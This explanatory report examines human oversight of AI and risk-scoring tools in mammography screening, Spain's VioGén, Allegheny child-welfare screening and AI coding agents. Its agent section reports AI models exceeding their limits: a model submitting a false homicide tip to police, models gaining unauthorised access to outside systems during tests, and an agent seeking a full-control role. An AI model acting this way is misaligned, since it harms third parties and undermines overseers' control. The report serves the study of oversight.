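Hiding the marks at first gives radiologists a chance to form their own view. But the MASAI radiologists had access to the risk score throughout, so their first judgement was not independent of the AI. Lång and colleagues chose this deliberately, hoping that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms if they knew the risk was low and miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high. All AI-supported readings followed the same procedure, so the trial can't show whether hiding the marks helped.

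*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a joint meeting even if neither radiologist had seen anything suspicious. This keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' readings, but every mammogram still needs two radiologists.

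Independence between human readers matters too. In the region where MASAI took place, the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. Two radiologists judging each mammogram separately might therefore have found more cancers than the trial's usual double reading did, which would have set a higher standard for the AI procedure.

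### Who reads, and how much

AI-supported screening also gives radiologists less practice. If a department cut its readings by 44 per cent and kept the same staff, a radiologist who used to read 5,000 mammograms a year would read about 2,800. The department could set a minimum number of readings for each radiologist and assign fewer people to screening, but it would then have fewer trained substitutes.

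Of the 16 radiologists in MASAI, 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone in the AI group. Beginners were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions in the laboratory, so a department that installed the software without this rule would be taking a risk that the trial did not test. A department that adopts the rule has to decide where new radiologists will get their two years of practice.

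The MASAI radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read for the AI group or for the double-reading group, which was read without AI. Over about 20 months, they did roughly half of their sessions without AI. If working with AI had dulled their skills, they should have found fewer cancers than usual in the double-reading group, but they found 5.0 per 1,000 women, about the programme's usual rate. This is encouraging, but it applies to radiologists who practise without AI about half the time.

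Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in it that starting is easy because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. But a region that only connected the software would have no die and no sessions without AI.

A hospital could keep a small, randomly chosen share of sessions without AI. Sánchez suggests regularly checking how well doctors perform unaided, though he notes that nobody knows how often to check or how large a drop would matter. In breast screening, routine sessions would be a poor test of one person's skill, because 1,000 mammograms contain only about five cancers that a radiologist would normally find. Testing radiologists on old mammograms with known outcomes would measure their skill more clearly and take only an afternoon,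 although people may try harder when they know they are being tested.

### Learning about the missed cancers

Radiologists normally find out what happened to the women they recall. Hernström and colleagues think this feedback may have increased radiologists' trust in the AI and may partly explain why the gain in detection grew from 20 per cent in the first 80,000 women to 29 per cent in the whole trial. But feedback on recalled women shows only the tool's successes and false alarms. If a radiologist and the AI both miss a cancer, the radiologist learns of it only after someone diagnoses it, perhaps two years later, and only if the department tells them. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies find AI-supported reading safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much.

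In earlier studies, 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. A department could send every interval cancer back to the radiologist who cleared the woman, with the original images, the AI's score and any marks. MASAI's AI group had 82 interval cancers and 16 radiologists, so each radiologist would have had about five to review.

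## Risk scores in policing and child protection

A radiologist who doubts an AI tool can look at the image again, but police officers and social workers have less to check a risk score against, because it predicts something that may or may not happen in the coming months. In Spain, officers use a score to decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use one to help decide whether to investigate a report about a child. Staff in both places may depart from the score. Spanish officers seem to have done so rarely, but Allegheny staff did so often, even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

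### How VioGén sets a risk level

Spain's interior ministry introduced its system, VioGén, in 2007. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, covering the history of violence, the man's behaviour, the woman's vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, explains that the program adds up the weights of the indicators present and converts the total into a risk level. In an earlier version of the form, a total up to 9.35 meant "no risk appreciated" and anything above 45.28 meant extreme risk, but the ministry keeps the current formula secret.

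The designers set the lowest cut-off so that few women in danger would fall below it, even if this meant many false alarms. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available for protecting them. The levels therefore partly reflect what the police can provide, and a "low" score does not mean that a woman is safe. But the cut-offs are fixed numbers, so a budget cut would not change anyone's score until somebody revised the form. Eticas goes too far when it concludes that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" scores as the police can afford.

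Each risk level has protection measures that the police must apply. At the lowest scores, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Women at high risk may get an officer escort, and those at extreme risk get 24-hour police protection, according to BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

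Officers can raise the risk level but never lower it. Under the current rules, in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), they are to raise it when they see signs of danger that the form doesn't cover and think the woman needs more protection. If nothing new happens, they reassess extreme cases within 72 hours, high-risk cases within seven days and medium-risk cases within 30. They reassess low-risk cases within 60 days if a court has ordered measures against the man, and within 90 if not.

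### What the 95 per cent figure leaves out

Officers left the score unchanged in 95 per cent of cases, according to a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona that Eticas cites. The BBC and AlgorithmWatch also give this figure and date it to 2014, so it probably has a single origin, and it is older than the present form. Eticas concludes from it that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. (In one passage Eticas turns the figure into 95 per cent of officers, which would be a different finding.)

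VioGén's rules make a high agreement rate even weaker evidence of reliance than usual. An officer who thinks a score is too high is not allowed to lower it, and the unchanged score counts as agreement.

The officer's own judgement also goes into the score. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes interviews with two policewomen who said that nearly every indicator requires the officer to interpret what the woman says. For example, the officer has to decide whether a man's jealousy is excessive or how serious an assault was. An officer who believes a woman is in danger may answer "yes" to the doubtful items, which raises the score without the officer having to change it afterwards.

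Finally, few women report another attack soon after the first report. Martínez Garay describes a study of 407 cases in which 20 women did so within three months. An officer who predicted these reports perfectly and raised only those 20 women's scores would have left 95 per cent of scores unchanged. Over six months, 49 women reported another attack, so the figure would have been 88 per cent. The real officers may have raised the wrong 5 per cent of scores, but the overall rate of unchanged scores can't show whether they did.

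*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) states that officers in most cases trusted the score "despite warning signs", and calls this automation bias. The 95 per cent figure does not show whether there were warning signs. The ministry could check by asking experienced assessors to read a random sample of old case files without seeing the scores. If the assessors often found good reasons to raise a level that the officer had left unchanged, that would be evidence of automation bias.

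Some errors also begin before the system produces a score. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had gone through the system, and more than 80 per cent described problems with the questionnaire. Many women answer it just after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Another waited at the police station from 4 pm until 4 am to avoid an officer who had called her a liar. Eticas found the women through a survivors' network and does not claim that they are typical. But if a frightened woman leaves out a death threat, the officer who accepts her low score has no evidence that it is wrong.

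### Women killed after a low rating

In Madrid in 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low, and the police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. They held her husband overnight, and seven weeks after his release he stabbed her to death, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The BBC reports that another woman, Lina, was killed after VioGén had rated her at medium risk.

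Such cases are not rare among the women who reported violence before a partner or former partner killed them. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues compiled these women's risk levels for 2007–2016, 2019 and 2020. The table compares them with the distribution of risk levels among active cases in 2015, which Eticas took from government statistics.

| Risk level | Women killed after a report | Share of active cases, 2015 | Cases that ended in a killing, 2013–2015 |
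|---|---|---|---|
| No risk appreciated | 46 | 68.05% | 0.01% |
| Low | 27 | 26.11% | 0.02% |
| Medium | 19 | 5.63% | 0.05% |
| High | 5 | 0.19% | 0.32% |
| Extreme | 0 | 0.01% | No figure |

Three-quarters of these women were at the two lowest risk levels. (The counts omit another 17 women who had made a report.) But about 94 per cent of active cases were at those levels, and a case at high risk was roughly 30 times as likely to end in a killing as one at the lowest level. The real difference in danger may be larger, because women at high risk also had more protection. The score therefore did separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones. At the lowest level, about one case in 10,000 ended in a killing, and an officer would need specific information to identify it in advance.

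Of 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 after making a report, 71 had no protection order. Eticas treats these 71 as cases that VioGén had wrongly rated as low or no risk, but judges decide on protection orders and the data did not include the women's scores, so the figure does not show how VioGén rated them. The same problem affects Eticas's finding that VioGén gave lower scores to women without children. Among the women killed, 6 of 21 without children had protection, compared with 48 of 100 mothers, but judges' decisions could explain the difference.

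In 2019 the ministry added a second scale for the risk of homicide. When this scale shows a high risk, the program automatically raises a case from one of the two lowest levels to medium or high. In tests, the scale flagged about 80 per cent of the cases that ended in a killing. At that rate it would flag about 13 of the roughly 16 women who are killed in a typical year after making a report. But in the first nine months of 2024, an average of almost 11,000 cases were flagged at any one time, or about 850 for each of those 13 women. Martínez Garay and colleagues argue that the scale is a sound basis for giving more women police protection, but not for jailing the men before trial. They also think it unreasonable to expect any algorithm to prevent every killing. Most of the women killed had never made a report, so they had no score.

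More worryingly, VioGén may underrate the danger to women born outside Spain. Surveys find that they suffer more violence, and more serious violence, than women born in Spain, yet they are especially common at VioGén's lowest risk levels. The ministry says this is because they report fewer new attacks after the first. If they are attacked just as often but return to the police less, their scores will be too low. Martínez Garay and colleagues found that between 2015 and 2021, about five times as many foreign-born women as Spanish-born women, per head of population, were killed after making a report. This doesn't prove that the score is to blame, but if the ministry investigated and told officers about any such weakness, they could allow for it.

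### The 2025 revision

A new platform, VioGén-2, began operating in October 2024 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025), and new rules took effect on 30 June 2025. The rules set four risk levels (low, medium, high and extreme). They no longer include the label "no risk appreciated", which covered about 45 per cent of active cases in 2021. One lawyer had told Eticas that women felt deceived when they reported violence and found that nobody believed them.

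To improve the quality of the answers, the Ministerio del Interior also tells officers to check the woman's account against other sources and to leave as few items as possible marked "not known". Officers can redo the first assessment until they send the case to court, up to a limit of 72 hours, which gives a woman in shock some time to remember more. They must also tell her her risk level and which indicators matter most in her case. Eticas found that 35 per cent of the women it interviewed had never learned their level.

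These changes are sensible, but the figures on unchanged scores and killings all predate them. The ministry has hired Miguel Hernández University to review and improve the system's instruments, according to Ground News' *The New Viogen-2 System Will Improve Risk Assessment in Gender-Based Violence*. A review of the form would be more useful if it also recorded when and why officers raise a score and what happens to the woman afterwards.

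Martínez Cristóbal, of Rey Juan Carlos University, argues that such systems weaken officials' capacity to decide, and wants to reserve some public decisions for human judgement. VioGén's status under the EU AI Act is also unsettled. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* predicts that it will count as high-risk, but Martínez Garay doubts that the version she studied met the Act's definition of AI.

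### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the child-welfare hotline, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. The tool uses county records on the family, including past welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health, to estimate the risk that the county will remove each child from home and the risk that someone will call about the child again. It shows the screener the highest result as a score from 1 to 20.

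If the removal score for any child is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a screener can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves. Nesta's *Human vs Machine* quotes the tool's developers, who wrote that such tools "cannot and should not replace sound clinical judgment".

For some time after the launch, a fault made the tool wrongly read certain records as zero, so some families with a long history appeared to have little or none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those screeners had seen. Nobody could ethically have planted such errors in reports about real children. The study covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and leaves out those the law required the county to investigate.

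| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All, both before and after the launch | About 45% |
| Should have had the "mandatory" label, before the launch | 58% |
| Should have had the label, after the launch | 71% |
| Had the label on screen | 66% |
| Had the label on screen by mistake | 57% |

The screeners took the tool's scores into account, choosing more high-scoring reports and fewer low-scoring ones than before. But they and their supervisors also overrode it, declining to investigate a third of the reports that carried the label and a larger share of those it had labelled wrongly.

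The clearest evidence comes from reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15. Screeners sent almost 60 per cent of these reports for investigation when the correct score was higher than the one displayed, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those visited in the first group and 15 per cent in the second. Screeners seem to have spotted many of the families whose risk the tool had understated.

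They were less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the top scores, they treated reports with overstated scores much like correctly scored ones. Reports with mistaken labels still led to an investigation more often than reports overall (57 per cent against 45 per cent), so some families may have been investigated because of the error. The label may not be the reason, though, since many of these families probably had fairly high correct scores too.

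The "correct" score is only the tool's own estimate from better data, so a screener who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong. The figures also do not show what happened to children whose families nobody visited.

Among reports that should have had the "mandatory" label, the share investigated was about the same whatever score the screener saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If the score shown made no difference to these reports, it is unclear why their investigation rate rose from 58 to 71 per cent when the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool because they found no other change at that time. Perhaps the tool prompted screeners to study the records more closely, or there were too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference.

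### Why staff might keep one score and reject another

The 5 per cent of scores that officers changed in Spain and the 34 per cent of labelled reports that Allegheny dismissed measure different things. Comparing them does not show that the Spanish police trusted their tool too much and the Allegheny screeners did not.

| | VioGén | Allegheny tool |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | An officer's answers on a form | County databases |
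| What the score does | Sets the minimum protection | Informs a decision to investigate |
| Permitted departures | Upwards only | Either way |
| Known rate of departure | 5% of all scores | 34% of reports labelled "mandatory" |

The difference probably comes partly from access to other information, rather than from the kind of task, since both tools predict the future. Allegheny's screeners heard the call and could open the same records that the tool was misreading, so they had evidence against a wrong score. The pattern of their decisions is hard to explain unless they used it. An officer in Spain has just typed most of what he knows into the form, so he has less other information to check the result against. He may still have noticed something that the form doesn't capture, and several women and lawyers told Eticas that the form gives too little weight to psychological abuse. Nobody has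 tested this explanation by giving some staff less information than others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues, who also talked to county staff, think training mattered, because the screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. Bainbridge had a similar worry about automated plants that depended on the skills of former manual operators. The county could test whether the training mattered by comparing screeners who joined before August 2016 with those who joined later. In Spain, only about 2,000 of the 27,000 officers who monitor VioGén cases specialised in this kind of violence, according to Eticas. The policewomen whom Martínez Garay's team interviewed praised the ministry's courses but said there were not enough places. These findings are a good reason to train more officers, but they don't show that specialists change scores more often or more accurately.

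There is less evidence on how time pressure affects checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that the Allegheny screeners had time to look at the records. Eticas cites a report that Spanish officers relied more on the score when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload, but has no data on how this affected women's protection. Social workers doing similar screening in London told Nesta that they had to process 10 to 15 cases a day. People with half an hour for each case will probably check less, but neither the Spanish nor the Allegheny evidence shows how much less.

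Overriding a score can also create work for the person who does it, or for colleagues. In Allegheny, requiring a supervisor's approval did not stop overrides, but it may have discouraged some. The published figures count only final decisions, so they don't show how many dismissals supervisors refused, or how many screeners never asked for approval. They also don't show whether the supervisors' reviews caught mistakes. In Spain, raising a score commits the police to more protection. If the officer's unit can't provide it, the officer must inform whoever controls the resources and record the problem in the system. Some officers may therefore hesitate to raise a score, but this is a guess.

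The effect of blame is harder to assess, because it can push people in either direction. If a man kills a woman after an officer has accepted a low score, the officer can blame the program, and Eticas notes that it is unclear who is responsible for the risk level. But an officer who fears blame for a death can protect himself by raising the score, since raising it for a woman who turns out to be safe will rarely cause a scandal. Fear of blame would then lead to many increases, which seems inconsistent with the 95 per cent figure. In Allegheny, fear of blame should have made staff reluctant to dismiss families with the "mandatory" label, yet staff often dismissed them.

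Screeners in Allegheny corrected scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high. Fear of blame could explain this, as screeners might have feared missing an endangered child more than investigating a family needlessly. But the fault also hid family history that screeners could find in the records, which probably made understated scores easier to spot. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not measure what screeners feared, and the experiments on accountability in other fields had mixed results.

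The county could use its existing records to learn more about the effect of the label and the approval rule. Screeners can dismiss a report with a removal score of 17 without approval but need approval at 18, although the families differ little in estimated risk. If the share of reports investigated jumps between 17 and 18, much of the jump is probably due to the label and the approval rule. To separate the two effects, the county could keep the label but drop the approval rule for some reports chosen at random, and ask screeners to give a one-line reason for each dismissal.

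## Staff who supervise AI agents

A call screener in Allegheny County weighs one score against a family's records, while an employee who supervises an AI agent may have to judge hundreds of actions in a day, many of them steps in one long task. The agent also writes the summary that employees often use to check its work.

### From a request to a changed system

Companies use agents heavily in software operations, the work of keeping programs running and up to date. An engineer might ask an agent to find out why a web shop's payments are failing. The agent reads the error logs, makes a plan, edits several files, runs tests and, if its permissions allow, releases the new version. The engineer can approve each command before it runs, watch and interrupt, or review only the finished change.

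According to the blogger paddo in *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026), the web-hosting company Vercel handles about six million deployments a day, and its head said in June 2026 that AI agents triggered more than half of them, up from under 3 per cent six months earlier. These deployments include previews that the public never sees, so agents may start a much smaller share of the changes to live websites.

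Long tasks also leave more room for error. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰), if its errors are unrelated and it corrects none of them. Agents do correct some of their mistakes, for example when a test fails. But a reviewer who checks the work only at the end has to find an error that could be in any of the 20 steps.

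An AI agent's finished result may not show its error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked its agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full control of the account, and an automated check stopped it. The billing data would have been just as readable with that role, so someone who tested only the result would probably have accepted it.

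### How developers check the work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits for agents in advance, planned tasks with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them work. They usually gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was often little to watch.

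Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code. One who only wanted to change a font size spent quite a bit of time working out how the code worked. When a developer asked for a correction, the agent might change other things too, and the developer then had to start the whole review again. Developers coped by taking four shortcuts.

- They treated the agent's plan as a description of what it had done, although agents don't always follow their plans.
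- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. If the agent also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding could be in both.
- They skimmed summaries, method names and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

The last shortcut is the most worrying, because it makes people rely on the agent most where they are least able to notice its mistakes. Another developer gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when their answers matched, but agents trained on similar material can make the same mistake.

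Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Some developers also put in more effort when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. The interviews give only an early and limited picture, since agents now take on longer tasks and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

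### What a 97 per cent approval rate hides

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands and changes to files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This closely resembles the alert fatigue seen in hospitals.

Users approved 97 per cent of these requests. A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, and Anthropic accepts that most of the requests were probably routine. Users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presented, so they were clearly willing to disagree with it, although they may have rejected some plans because they preferred another approach rather than because they had spotted a danger.

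An experiment commissioned by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and replaced the text of one of each tester's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if they approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

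The testers were not risking their own code, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is more informative than the overall rate. But if people who clicked quickly also got through more requests, some of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

None of these figures measures how often experts change their minds to follow an AI, because people who approve an agent's command have rarely decided beforehand which command they would run themselves.

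### Experience and volume

More experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. In an Anthropic study of Claude Code summarised by jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. (A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user.)

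This could mean that people learn when to step in, or that an agent with more freedom does more things that need stopping. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, in a copy published by The Greek Courier) notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may simply have been slow to switch to the setting they preferred. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those for whom the agent works well.

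An organisation has to match its reviewers' time to the agents' output. According to paddo, data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers showed a 31.3 per cent rise in changes merged without any review. How serious that is depends on the starting share, because the same rise could take it from 1 per cent to 1.3 or from 30 per cent to 39.

paddo also describes a New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders. At the time of review, 94 per cent considered AI-written code better than human code, yet 78 per cent reported more incidents in live systems that they could trace to it. Both answers can be right. A team that makes 100 changes a month, of which 5 per cent fail, has five failures. If agents raise the number of changes to 300 and lower the failure rate to 3 per cent, the team has nine.

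As paddo points out, neither source links particular reviewed changes to later failures. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports a finding that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. This figure would be more informative alongside the share that have had outages because of human-written code, which is probably close to all of them.

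### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that the design of agents is a deeper cause of the problem than a shortage of time. Developers judge agents mainly by speed and completed tasks. Users must do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, using information that arrives faster than anyone can read it.

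The second part of the argument, which Mitchell and her co-authors sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer", extends Bainbridge's point about fading skills to agent users. People who hand over their thinking to agents also get less practice at looking for evidence and doubting what they read.

They add that if a company trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads well, training may favour confident, simple summaries over accurate ones. The next version would then be even harder for users to check.

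The paper argues a position from existing research and reports no new experiment. Its claim that people struggle to follow agents has reasonable support, including the interviews with developers, although Passi worked on both papers. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is less direct. It includes developers' accounts of their own experience, research on older automation, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. To show that supervising agents causes the loss, researchers would have to test the same supervisors without an agent before and after months of use. The training effect is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

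One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to learn their weaknesses. This reply is partly persuasive, but the rise in interruptions among experienced users hints that people are adapting.

They want developers to build agents that make people think at important moments, for example by asking for the user's own decision before showing the agent's. They also propose measures for employers:

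- regular work without the agent, to keep up the knowledge that reviewers need
- breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for supervising long jobs
- reviewers who know the subject and don't benefit from approving the work
- a second person's review of actions with serious consequences, similar in purpose to the second operator whom Uber removed
- an end to output targets that reward quick approval
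- checks on the reviewers, such as planting known errors or noting when review times fall but approvals don't

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that checks on reviewers are a form of surveillance, which managers could misuse in appraisals. Employees may also learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. Anthropic's experiment, in effect a planted-error test, shows that a company can run one without endangering its systems. The paper suggests a break or retraining for reviewers who miss planted errors. But if 95 per cent of people miss them after 50 requests, retraining individuals makes little sense, and the employer should reduce the number of requests.

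### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.

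The model's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A reviewer who checked the model's actions against that list could have passed the false homicide tip as permitted.

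The police did not know they were part of a test. Their website's spam filter stopped Claude's false tip from reaching investigators, and they learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic describes the real-world effects of these cases as minimal. It has changed its training to make such behaviour less likely, and has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. Switching off access is a stricter limit than a longer list of forbidden actions, because nobody has to predict what a random web page will contain.

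### Too many records for people to read

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious set of incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during four cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the people who set up the tests had mistakenly connected them to the open internet. An employee approving each step would probably have believed the same description and taken the actions for part of the exercise. The crew of USS Gettysburg were similarly unaware that their identification equipment had failed.

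Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed some transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 153,000 hours to review the 9.2 million, or 77 years of full-time work.

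This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. That is encouraging, but four cases are a small test, and a Claude model may overlook in another model's transcript what it would overlook in its own. Having people read a random sample would not rule out missed incidents either, because if they read 2,000 transcripts and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670. A better test would be to add staged incidents to the transcripts and see whether the search finds them.

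Anthropic has also built an automated check that looks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access while a model is working. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The person then investigates a stopped task instead of approving a stream of requests.

### Automated checks and selective review

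Anthropic makes a similar case for ordinary users of Claude Code. In the tool's "auto mode", an automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic tested this check on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers. The full breakdown can be calculated from the totals Anthropic published.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
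| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The check alone stopped 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total only to 943. The testers caught just 5 per cent of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked.

These results don't measure how often the check blocks harmless commands. This matters because a check that blocked every command would stop all 1,053 dangerous ones but would be useless. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions include a block, but some of those blocks may be mistakes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more changes.

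The company's data from real work are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. A manager can change the default for a whole organisation, so the choice between manual and automated approval is partly organisational. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

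Some users already review selectively. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks them when he needs to, but he checks every comment before it goes out when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes a wider move towards relying on evidence the agent can produce, such as test results and screenshots, and on a separate agent that reviews its requests.

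Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and fewer, better-chosen approvals, so they disagree with Anthropic mainly about whether people will still have the skill and attention to handle the decisions left to them. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval. The user must then judge a situation the agent could not resolve, perhaps after hours of attending to something else. The plant operators Bainbridge described faced the same difficulty when they had to respond to an alarm.

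The same question arises with on-call work, in which engineers respond to failures at any hour. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses Boris Tane's proposal to let agents respond first and call a person only for problems they can't solve. Hochstein sees this as automating a control system with some of the most complex software ever built, and expects strange incidents to follow. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that agents are excellent at reading logs but weaker at telling a cause from a coincidence. Engineers learn to tell the two apart partly by dealing with simple failures, most of which agents would handle under Tane's proposal.

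## Organisational conditions that the cases share

In each case, other people had largely decided beforehand what the person using the tool would know about it, how much time there would be to check it, and who else might catch a mistake. This was true of jobs as different as those of a missile crew, a child-welfare screener, and an engineer approving an agent's fiftieth command.

| Tool | Human's task | Failure | Precursors documented | Evidence that they mattered |
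|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Aegis air defence | Authorise or stop shots | Crews shot down friendly and civilian aircraft | Patriot: automatic mode as default, thin training. Gettysburg: little joint practice, faults not reported upwards | Moderate. An engineering psychologist predicted Patriot's errors, but several conditions changed together |
| Uber's test car | Watch the road and take over | Operator looked away and the car killed a pedestrian | One operator instead of two, Volvo's braking switched off, video seldom checked | Strong for the braking, moderate for the rest |
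| Air France 447's autopilot and stall protection | Fly by hand after a disconnection | Crew stalled the aircraft and did not recognise it | No practice at high altitude, earlier incidents thought to be under control | Moderate. Other crews made some of the same mistakes and flew on safely |
| Hospital sepsis alerts and image-reading AI | Examine flagged patients, judge images | False alerts and missed cases; doctors followed wrong advice in experiments | Little local testing, no time set aside for alerts | Strong that accuracy varies between hospitals, weak on harm to patients |
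| VioGén | Fill in a form and raise the score if necessary | Men killed women whom the police had rated at low risk | Few specialist officers, too few training places | Weak. Nobody has measured how often officers missed warning signs |
| Allegheny screening tool | Decide which reports to investigate | Tool showed wrong scores, many of which staff overcame | A data fault that lasted for some time | Good that staff resisted wrong scores, but the reasons are untested |
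| AI agents | Approve commands or review finished work | People approved dangerous commands; some incidents went unnoticed for months | Too many requests and records, tests wrongly connected to the internet | Moderate for the number of requests, limited for the rest |

The number of precursors on record depends partly on how thoroughly each case was investigated. NTSB investigators had Uber's internal documents and video of the driver's seat. No comparable investigation of a killing after a low VioGén rating appears to be public, so VioGén's short list of precursors isn't evidence that the Spanish police organised the work better than Uber did.

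### Six patterns and their exceptions

Uber is the clearest example of an organisation that kept one person as the last safeguard after removing others. USS Gettysburg doesn't fit, because a room full of sailors and the rest of the strike group could have stopped the shots. The Swedish screening trial is a more awkward exception, because it removed the second radiologist for most mammograms and the radiologists found more cancers. But the trial replaced the second radiologist with a program and counted the cancers that radiologists missed, whereas Uber gave the second operator's work to the driver.

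Patriot crews' training after 1991 and Airbus's training manual were both based on the assumption that the automation would work. Uber, by contrast, trained its operators for a hazard that the software handled badly. The Navy had also warned crews for decades that identification equipment could be faulty, but Gettysburg's sailors needed to know that it was faulty that night, which they could not have learned in training.

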